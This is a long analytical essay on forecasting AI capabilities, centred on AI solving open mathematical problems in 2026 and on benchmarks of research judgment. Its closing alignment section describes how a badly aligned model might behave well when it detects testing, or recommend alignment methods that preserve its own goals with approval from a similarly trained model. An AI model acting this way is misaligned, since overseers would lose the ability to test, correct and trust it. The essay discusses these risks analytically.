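If a task splits into parts that a checker can test separately, a wrapper can solve it even when the bare model practically never would. Suppose a proof consists of ten lemmas and a model proves each one 10% of the time. The model would write the whole proof correctly once in ten billion attempts. If Lean checks each lemma and the system keeps those that pass, it needs ten attempts per lemma on average, or about 100 in all.

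Someone still has to find the right lemmas. If the model proposes a workable list once in 1,000 tries and the system gives up on each list after 200 attempts, the search takes about 200,000 attempts. That may be feasible, but the forecaster would have to know these rates in advance, and nobody knows them for an open problem.

No amount of searching helps if one necessary part has a pass rate of effectively zero. If a lemma's pass rate is one in a trillion and each attempt costs one cent, proving it would cost about $10 billion, however easy the other nine lemmas were.

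Critique cannot supply a missing idea if the critic doesn't have it either. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when an error comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, the model's own feedback cannot identify what is missing. A literature search can supply a missing fact if someone has published it, and a mathematician can suggest an approach. If nobody has had the idea, the model has to produce it at least once, and the checker can only confirm that it worked.

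If the critic shares the author's blind spot, the system may instead report success on a wrong answer. For that kind of mistake a is zero, and a longer search will eventually find a wrong answer that the critic accepts. A critic from another developer may catch some of these mistakes, but the nine judges that were worth only two suggest that different models share many of them. A checker like Lean avoids this problem for proofs because its kernel applies fixed rules and does not learn what looks convincing from the same text as the model.

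## How the methods fared on open mathematical problems

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of forecasting methods, because people stated them long before any model could solve them and a claimed solution can be checked. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when an AI solved Millennium Prize Problems. Häggström quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying in 2024 that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet".

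### What forecasters expected

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences were asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked its experts an easier question, in which AI that had "substantially" assisted with a solution would also count. The table lists these and other forecasts on the subject.

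| Forecaster | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | AI solves a problem of this kind | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | AI settles a Millennium problem independently and a journal publishes it | Median August 2035 |
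| Metaculus, June 2026 | The same | Median December 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 2040s |
| Metaculus, days before the proof | The same | 2035 |
| Terence Tao, October 2026 | Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 2050 |

The Metaculus question on the Riemann hypothesis did not require AI involvement, so its forecasters were estimating that people and machines together would need until 2035. Häggström relates that Tao, a Fields medallist who has worked closely with AI systems, suggested 2050 only about a month before the proof.

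A probability such as Todd's 7% is harder to score, because events with a probability of 7% happen about one time in 14. But someone who had said 50% would have given the outcome about seven times as high a probability, and Todd calls the 7% estimate "woefully off".

Few people had predicted anything faster. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy". In September 2024, Marcus had also accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis.

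### From Olympiad gold to ten open problems

Three people at OpenAI took two months to reach a gold-medal score at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They used general reinforcement learning instead of formal proofs, and the model replied that it could not solve the sixth problem. The researchers stressed that competition problems are far from research mathematics.

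In October 2025, OpenAI said that AI had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) recounts that the solutions were already in the literature, but the problems were so obscure that few people had noticed. AI systems did later solve several Erdős problems that were still open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a benchmark of unsolved problems, called these results "glimmers" but described them as hard to interpret because nobody knew how hard mathematicians had tried to solve the problems.

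A better test came in February 2026, when 11 mathematicians posed ten unpublished research problems under the name First Proof. OpenAI thought at least five of its model's attempts were probably correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". That was a fair summary of the week's results, but OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) points out that at least two of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them.

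In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten more long-standing problems in fields from coding theory to group theory. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that no one had made progress on the main question of any of these ten problems for at least a decade.

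The solutions were cheap, though accounts of the cost differ. Willison took OpenAI to mean less than $2,000 per problem. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes a figure of roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed "to find solutions to these problems", which would be about $200 each if it covers all ten.

### Navier–Stokes and the October release

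In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem on whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that leading mathematicians clashed over the announcement. Todd expects that formal validation could take several years, which would also delay the resolution of the Metaculus question on Millennium problems.

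The same internal model produced the papers released on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. The share it fully solved is probably lower, since Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the results "either resolve or make substantial progress" on the problems.

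According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. For nine AI solutions with usable data, Binder estimates an average of 2.7 × 10^19 operations, costing $110. Translating a solution into Lean cost more than finding it, at about $940. Navier–Stokes took 6.5 × 10^23 operations and cost $2.7 million, roughly 24,000 times the average.

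These prices exclude failed attempts. If a failed attempt also cost $110, trying 4,000 problems would cost $440,000, or about $1,200 for each of the 372 results. That is still far less than a mathematician's salary for about four months, the minimum human effort Binder assumes per problem.

One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis itself. The zeta function starts as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers s. Its important zeros all have a real part between 0 and 1. Let θ be the smallest number that none of these real parts exceeds, let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and let Li(x) be the standard smooth estimate of that number. Then, for some constant K:

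|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ K × x^θ × log x

The Riemann hypothesis is that θ is 1/2, the lowest possible value. Before October, nobody could rule out that θ was 1, which would make the bound useless. The new result, known as quasi-Riemann, showed that θ is less than 1 by giving the first zero-free strip, a band of fixed width next to the line with real part 1 that contains no zeros. For primes up to 10^100, x^θ is 10^100 if θ is 1, 10^90 if θ is 0.9 and 10^50 if θ is 1/2, so a strip can be a historic advance but still fall far short of the full hypothesis.

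In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that quasi-Riemann had seemed "complete science fiction".

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. Its history shows how much a forecaster would have needed to know. Alpöge's timeline, in the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, covers 41 days. It begins with a result from OpenAI's October release, referred to in the letter as the Stepanov determinant, and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

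Sergei Stepanov had found an elementary proof for an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The proof relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, because defining one would require something like a derivative of a whole number.

Alpöge thought of combining two methods from a much simpler "toy setting" and guided Claude, Anthropic's model, to the right analogous situation. Their ideas led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain imitates some multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and mentions tens of similar moments.

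The human chose the direction, and the model did most of the work near the end. Alpöge and Claude also wrote the argument in Lean without unproved assumptions, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified it.

### What each method would have said

The table applies the four methods to the Riemann hypothesis at three dates before the proof. The time-horizon row assumes 2 million hours of expert work, as in the earlier example, and a range of doubling times that researchers had already published.

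| Method | November 2025 | August 2026 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute curves | No date | No date | No date |
| Time horizons | 2032 to 2036 | 2032 to 2035 | No new measurement |
| Comparing generations | Research problems next, no date | Famous problems next, no date | Riemann hypothesis plausible, no date |
| Time horizons with a wrapper allowance | 2028 at the earliest | 2028 at the earliest | No new measurement |

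Compute curves could not be fitted in November 2025 because models had solved almost no open problems of any importance. By August 2026, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems on Epoch AI's benchmark, according to a comment thread at Understanding AI. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%, and the solved problems were mostly the less interesting ones. The October release added far more successes, but they were on different problems and came from a different model, with no published figure for its training compute.

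Forecasts based on time horizons gave definite dates, but all of them were much too late. At the fastest doubling time then reported, 135 days, a horizon of five hours at the end of 2025 grows to about 32 hours a year later, so the forecast would have been right only if the Riemann hypothesis took one working week to solve.

The method does better on the October release. Binder's minimum human time of 0.37 years per problem is about 740 hours. With a horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR's old task suite could reliably measure, the logistic curve with the illustrative slope of 0.7 gives a pass rate of 2%. That predicts 80 successes on 4,000 problems, and the actual count was up to 372. The exponential curve predicts practically none. This favours the logistic curve, which has the longer tail, though the comparison uses a minimum for the human time, a horizon measured on software tasks and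 a count that includes partial solutions. For a task of 2 million hours, however, even the logistic curve gives less than one chance in 100,000.

Comparing model generations gave different results depending on the measure used. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 61 on a general index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecaster who looked only at that index in early September would have seen no jump. Yet an internal version of Astra had solved the ten August problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of mathematical questions with known answers.

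A comparison within mathematics would have clearly shown the direction of progress. In 15 months, models went from competition problems to research problems that specialists had already solved, then to problems nobody had solved. OpenAI announced one major result in May, ten in August and 372 in October. Steinhardt's first-order method would have projected that rate forward. But the counts partly reflect how many problems OpenAI chose to try, and they don't show how many steps remained between a zero-free strip and the full hypothesis.

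The allowance for wrappers in the chain-of-thought section was zero to four years. Subtracting the full four years from the most optimistic horizon forecast gives late 2028, although this counts some progress twice because the horizon trend already includes better wrappers. That date was two years late, but it was the closest of the dated forecasts.

The allowance also covered the wrong things. Almost all the October results came from a single agent with a single prompt, so they needed no elaborate software. The Navier–Stokes result needed an enormous amount of computation. If that had consisted of independent runs at the average price, the pass rate would have been about one in 24,000, and four attempts would all have failed 99.98% of the time. The Riemann proof needed a mathematician with a good idea, and no one has ever measured the compute-equivalent gain from that.

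A cruder method, using the rate at which open problems are resolved, would have done better over short periods. Binder ranked open problems by how often they are mentioned in titles and abstracts in zbMATH Open, an index of the mathematical literature. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians resolved about 1% of the top 300 each year. From May 2026, the rate was about 60% per problem per year. The chance that a particular problem will be resolved within 40 days is 0.1% at the earlier rate and 6% at the later one.

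Mowshowitz reports that when someone asked Claude for the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude's estimate was below even the historical rate for human mathematicians. A forecaster in October could have estimated a few per cent by counting recent solutions, though Binder's exact rate was not available until December and includes the Riemann proof itself.

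### Signals that few forecasters acted on

By the autumn of 2026, there was public evidence that mathematics was changing quickly. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes an August workshop at OpenAI whose premise was that AI would become "robustly superhuman" at mathematics. In early September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Google had also made advances. Before the October release, AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians that advises AI companies, said on its website that OpenAI had reported "a large number of significant results" and asked the mathematical community how the company should release them.

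People who used the models every day had noticed earlier. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) gives a timeline of how AI felt for serious mathematics: "toys" in 2024, "useful stuff sometimes" in early autumn 2025, and "holy god" in early 2026.

People also had good reasons for doubt. The embarrassment over the Erdős problems had taught them to distrust announcements. Willison noted that OpenAI did not say in August how many problems it had tried without success. The comment thread at Understanding AI included a guess that the company had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried, and a report that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had said attempts on Millennium problems had failed. Anyone who took those failures as evidence that the goal was distant would have been wrong within about a month.

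Outsiders could not check for themselves because the models were unreleased. Their best substitute was a test such as Epoch AI's. It gave each model four runs per problem, with a million tokens per run and access to Python, a command line and web search (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026). If a model failed all four runs on a problem, that ruled out only pass rates above 53%, at 95% confidence.

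Todd's explanation of the 7% estimate is probably the most instructive, because it concerns how to use measured scores to predict results on unsolved tasks. Todd underestimated how fast models would master FrontierMath, and overestimated the gap between hard questions with known answers and problems that need a new insight. OpenAI's Olympiad team had stressed a similar gap. Todd's assumption about the gap was reasonable but had hardly any data behind it, and it determined the forecast.

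Some forecasts were also out of date. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users do not update their forecasts, so their real expectation in November was probably earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. On the separate Millennium question, the median date was four months later in June 2026 than it had been in August 2025, and the unit-distance result came out during that period.

Aaronson blames a habit of moving the goalposts, in which people call each achievement unsurprising and promise to reconsider after the next one. This would explain why opinions changed slowly, but Metaculus forecasters did change theirs. Between July and November, their estimated date for the Riemann hypothesis moved at least five years earlier. They still expected a long wait after seeing the new results, although little of the wait remained.

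### Were the problems easier than believed?

After the Riemann proof, some people suggested that a problem solved sooner than expected may just have been easier than expected. Häggström reports that Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, accepted the point but replied that radically more efficient AI algorithms might then be "easier than expected" too.

The suggestion is hard to refute as an after-the-fact explanation. Any early solution fits it, because nobody can independently measure how difficult an open problem is. It is useful only if it includes a way to tell which problems were easy. One version would be that AI succeeded on neglected problems, which looked difficult because few people had tried them.

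Binder's ranking is evidence against neglect as the explanation for the models' success. Models solved 95 of the 300 most-studied problems in about six months, and they should have solved fewer of these if that explanation were right.

| Rank by mentions in the literature | Problems | Resolved since May 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 11–30 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 70 | 23 | 33% |
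| 101–300 | 200 | 63 | 32% |

The high share in the top ten may be luck. If every problem had the same 32% chance of being solved, five or more of the top ten would be solved about 18% of the time. Binder adds that developers may have put more effort into the most famous problems.

A problem's fame seems to be a poor measure of how hard it is for anyone, since human mathematicians also solved problems at about the same rate at every rank. Models might still have solved the easiest third of the problems at each level of fame.

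Explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI solutions in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the human solutions of the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds make up a third of both. These later results do not fit another version of the idea, that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, where one lucky construction is enough. The earlier unit-distance result did fit it.

In Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two unrelated problems from the October release. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems. Those problems may have been easier than they looked for anyone who knew the trick and thought to use it. The time people spend working on such problems would overstate their difficulty for a model that knows many specialists' techniques.

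The Riemann proof does not look like a simple argument that mathematicians had overlooked. Alpöge found "far more" mathematics in it than a student of the problem would have imagined necessary. Alpöge also expects others to simplify it greatly, perhaps at once, but even if this yields a short proof, finding it will have required a very long one first.

### Counting only the solved problems

Lists of successes make models look more capable than they are, because failures usually go unpublished. OpenAI's August announcement listed ten successes and no failures. In October, the company published the number of attempts, and about 91% of the problems had produced no reportable result.

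Listing the problems before anyone attempts them avoids much of this. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a fixed set of open problems that mathematicians have graded by significance, so that solving a minor one does not count as a breakthrough. The set has its own bias, because it includes only problems whose solutions a program can check. Binder's list does not have this restriction, but Binder compiled it after the results were known. The list does follow a mechanical rule that uses only the literature.

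Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as conceding that, with earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. That objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, even without a list of problems fixed in advance, because it was the problem people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign.

But one success on a famous problem is not enough to estimate how quickly the others will be solved. In the week after the proof, the price on a prediction market implied a more than 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. A rate of 60% per year would give about 48% over the same period, so traders were pricing P versus NP roughly as if it were an average problem from Binder's top 300.

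That estimate is probably too high. As with repeated attempts at a benchmark, models solve the problems with the highest pass rates first, so the remaining problems are harder on average than the solved ones. Better models and larger budgets push the solve rate back up, and no one has measured which effect is stronger.

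## Tasks whose answers cannot be checked quickly

Lean, a computer program, could confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but many other tasks have no equivalent. A research director who picks one project over another may wait years to learn how it turns out, and will never see how the rejected one would have gone. Philosophers still disagree about arguments that are centuries old. If progress on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to work like this, we can't infer much from the mathematical results of 2026 about when AI will be able to do it.

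### Noisy rewards and noisy scores

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A developer can have people or another model grade the attempts, but these graders make mistakes.

The simple model of reinforcement learning in the section on model generations shows how much the mistakes matter. In that model, a perfect checker multiplies the odds of a good answer (its probability divided by that of a bad one) by e^(1/c), where c is the strength of the penalty for changing the model's behaviour. Suppose instead that a grader accepts good answers with probability s and bad ones with probability f, at random. Then:

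new odds = old odds × e^((s − f)/c)

The table shows the effect when c is 0.1 and one answer in 1,000 is good before training.

| How often the grader is right | Good answers after training |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 77% | 18% |
| 60% | 0.7% |

Taking a majority vote over more independent grades can remove random errors. But if graders consistently prefer confident writing, the majority will favor it more reliably as more grades are added.

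Forecasters have a related problem, because they need a score whose meaning they can trust. Suppose that one of two options really is better and that each of two experts picks it with probability r, independently. Then:

probability that the experts agree = r² + (1 − r)²

If two experts agree 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore agree with either expert only about 87% of the time, and a model could score higher only by repeating that expert's mistakes. Experts with the same training may make the same mistakes, in which case they are right less often than their agreement suggests.

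### Judgment tasks at METR and Epoch AI

In a November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR extended the time-horizon measurements and also tested models on judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

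The first result, like any score of zero, could hide progress. The designs may have improved a lot from one model to the next without any being good enough to count as useful.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of human colleagues. The models had to gather context and use tools, which many benchmarks don't require. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

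*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models in November. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one ability score. A forecaster who converted index scores into real-work scores would have predicted similar results for both and missed the 17-point difference. If the October and November tests are comparable, Anthropic's leading model gained 17 points between them and OpenAI's gained nothing.

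Many of the faults were errors of judgment. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A developer who used such a model as a grader in training would reward the next model for the same faults.

### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

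Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It was 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Estimated agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%. These should be the easiest cases, since the experts had the clearest views on them.

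The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 tests out of 100, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the models scored within that range, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the leaders on general benchmarks of agent tasks.

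The results suggest that models are worse than experts at this task, but can't show how fast models are improving. Distinguishing a model that scores 65% from one that scores 60% would take roughly 750 pairs, and each pair needs several hard-to-find experts.

The test may also underestimate both the researchers and the models. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored only 48% at low reasoning effort, so more computation seems to help. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the model used very few tokens and had no web search. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it.

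Evaluators can avoid relying on preferences by asking models which experiment should follow a published study and comparing their suggestions with what researchers did next. However, a model may remember the paper. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* describes checking for this by giving the model only the title and list of authors and asking it to recall as many details as possible. The commenter had concentrated on follow-up experiments that were more or less necessary to test a paper's main claim. These are easier to score than original research directions but require less judgment.

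### Why TasteVal points the other way

On another benchmark of research judgment, the best model beat the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same kind of work on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. To separate judgment from programming skill, they divided the work as follows:

1. The person or model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment.
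2. A fixed coding agent implements it, runs it and reports the results.
3. The Researcher draws conclusions and designs the next experiment.
4. This continues until the Researcher has used 40 hours of computation on one chip or 120 hours have passed.

At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the better attempt as the baseline. They then compared how much computation the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

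compute multiplier = expert's compute / model's compute

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since.

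This does not contradict TASTE, because the two benchmarks test different skills. *TastyBench*, a LessWrong post on measuring research judgment, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. TASTE tests judgment about which proposals are worth pursuing, whereas TasteVal supplies the problem and tests only how well the Researcher works on it.

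Jaffe and Sherburn also deliberately made the tasks easy to verify. Scoring has little noise and typically takes less than ten minutes, so a Researcher soon learns whether an idea worked. TasteVal is therefore closer to programming than to choosing a research agenda, and its results fit the pattern of rapid progress on tasks that can be scored.

In a further experiment, the researchers measured how much the visible score helps by withholding the scoring method on four of the tasks and telling the models only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

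The three-month doubling time measures how quickly models reach a given result. The quality of their final results, relative to the expert's, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no clear acceleration. A model can thus become much more efficient at finding fairly good solutions without finding much better ones.

The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1 was less careful in interpreting results than the strongest human experts. The experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' official submissions by originality, and it found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so this does not show that models are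 less inventive than people. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

### Lag or lasting gap?

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that models' skill carries over to hard-to-check tasks after a delay of about two years. In Todd's view, critics see that models are worse at these tasks and wrongly conclude that they aren't improving. Todd thinks that tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer, and that models also generalise from checkable tasks to others. On this view, four more years of current trends would probably produce superhuman AI at many hard-to-check tasks. Better learning algorithms could make this happen sooner, and the search for them is probably checkable too.

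Todd's best evidence is LMCA, a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research that compares the scores models and experts give to more than 1,000 arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models have improved steadily, and would match experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

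Some of Todd's other examples are weaker. Books with a substantial share of AI-generated text now bring in about 10% of book revenue, and people who took a New York Times quiz preferred AI passages to passages by famous authors more than half the time. Both examples show that people like the writing, but whether people like it is a poor test of a philosophical argument, even if it is a reasonable test of a novel.

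Those who think the gap is structural expect fast progress to stay mostly where developers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted.

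Neither finding is conclusive. Naam's comparison covers only four months, and a company's work is messy in ways unrelated to checking answers. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that a program can score, although the data were too limited to rule one out. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of setup. Acceleration may therefore depend partly on which tasks developers have trained models for, and that can change.

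The hidden-score experiment in TasteVal gives a rough estimate of the lag. Opus 5.0 kept 49% of its multiplier when it could not see the score. If D is the doubling time, then:

lag = D × log2(1/0.49)

The lag is about three months at the recent doubling time of 3.0 months, and more than a year at the earlier doubling time of 14 months. Opus 4.5 kept 40%, so there is no sign that newer models depend more on a visible score. This supports Todd on tactical judgment, though the task still had a definite score that a model could guess, and both models usually built their own tests to replace it.

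The two positions lead to different predictions for the next two model generations. If each generation takes about a year, a two-year lag means the second one should handle hard-to-check tasks about as well as today's models handle comparable checkable ones. The table lists the observable results expected under each position.

| Measurement | Late 2026 | With a two-year lag | With a structural gap |
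|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with researchers in TASTE | 60% at best | Near the human 77% | Still close to chance |
| AI-designed evaluations that METR finds useful | None | Some in the first generation, many in the second | Few or none |
| Epoch AI tasks done to employee standard | None | Most | Mainly those with a factual answer |
| Share of the TasteVal multiplier kept when the score is hidden | 49% | Steady or rising | Falling |

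The evidence so far suggests that progress lags on tasks where feedback is slow or costly but eventually arrives. There is hardly any trend to extrapolate for choosing what to work on. A large rise on TASTE in the next generation would be strong evidence that progress on quickly checked tasks carries over to this skill. Another score near 60% would be less informative, because the test is too small to rule out moderate progress.

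### Could a future model solve alignment?

For many forecasters, the most important unsolved task is aligning AI: making AI systems reliably act as people intend, even when the systems are more capable than their overseers. Baig and colleagues write that automating safety research might become necessary if automated AI research outpaces people's ability to manage its risks.

Even the speed of that research is hard to measure. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

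Some alignment work has a usable score, such as the TasteVal task of making a model resist prompts designed to cause bad behaviour. Models will probably get good at such work whichever position is right. Baig and colleagues give examples of alignment work that has no such score, including forecasting the risks of systems that do not exist yet and detecting deception, which requires researchers to work out what a model believes and intends.

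"Solve alignment" also doesn't specify what counts as success, which a forecast needs. The forecast could be about when a model will produce a solution that experts accept, or about when it will produce one that works. These questions could have very different answers in alignment, whereas in mathematics they are nearly the same question because a proof checker can verify the solution.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's proposed solutions would work, that another ten in 1,000 are convincing but wrong, and that reviewers accept both kinds and reject the rest. Only one in 11 accepted proposals would work. If a developer then used the reviewers' verdicts for reinforcement learning with the same c of 0.1, the training would appear very successful because reviewers would accept more than 99% of the new proposals, but still only one in 11 of those would work.

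Experiments would expose some wrong solutions, but perhaps not the most dangerous ones. A badly aligned model may behave well in tests because it can detect that it is being tested, or because the tests don't include the conditions that would lead it to behave badly. Suppose a forecaster gives a proposed method a 20% chance of working, and expects a working method to pass the tests every time and a flawed one to pass 90% of the time. If the method passes, the probability that it works rises only to about 22%. The most important test is giving a much more capable system real power, and people may not be able to reverse the consequences if the method fails.

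The model that proposes the solution may itself be badly aligned. It could then have a reason to recommend a method that leaves its own goals intact, and a second model with similar training might approve it. More capable models could make this worse, because they would write more convincing arguments for methods that don't work.

Researchers can still partly check proposals by deliberately training a model to have a hidden flaw, then seeing whether a proposed method finds and removes it. They know the right answer in advance, so they can score the method and use the score for training. This turns part of alignment into a checkable task, though a method that finds planted flaws may miss flaws that arise on their own.

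## Why expert forecasts diverge

Expert forecasts of when AI will match people at all desk work differ by more than 20 years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in a spring 2026 survey put the date at 2050, assuming it comes this century. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The two groups used slightly different definitions, and the second had just seen new evidence, but both could look up the same benchmark scores.

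### The LEAP panel's record

The spring survey was part of LEAP, a series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. The Institute also puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some of the forecasts can now be compared with results.

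| What the experts forecast | Expert median | Result already reached |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score on hard problems, end of 2026 | 14% | 33% around the end of 2025 |
| The same score, end of 2030 | 33% | 33% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

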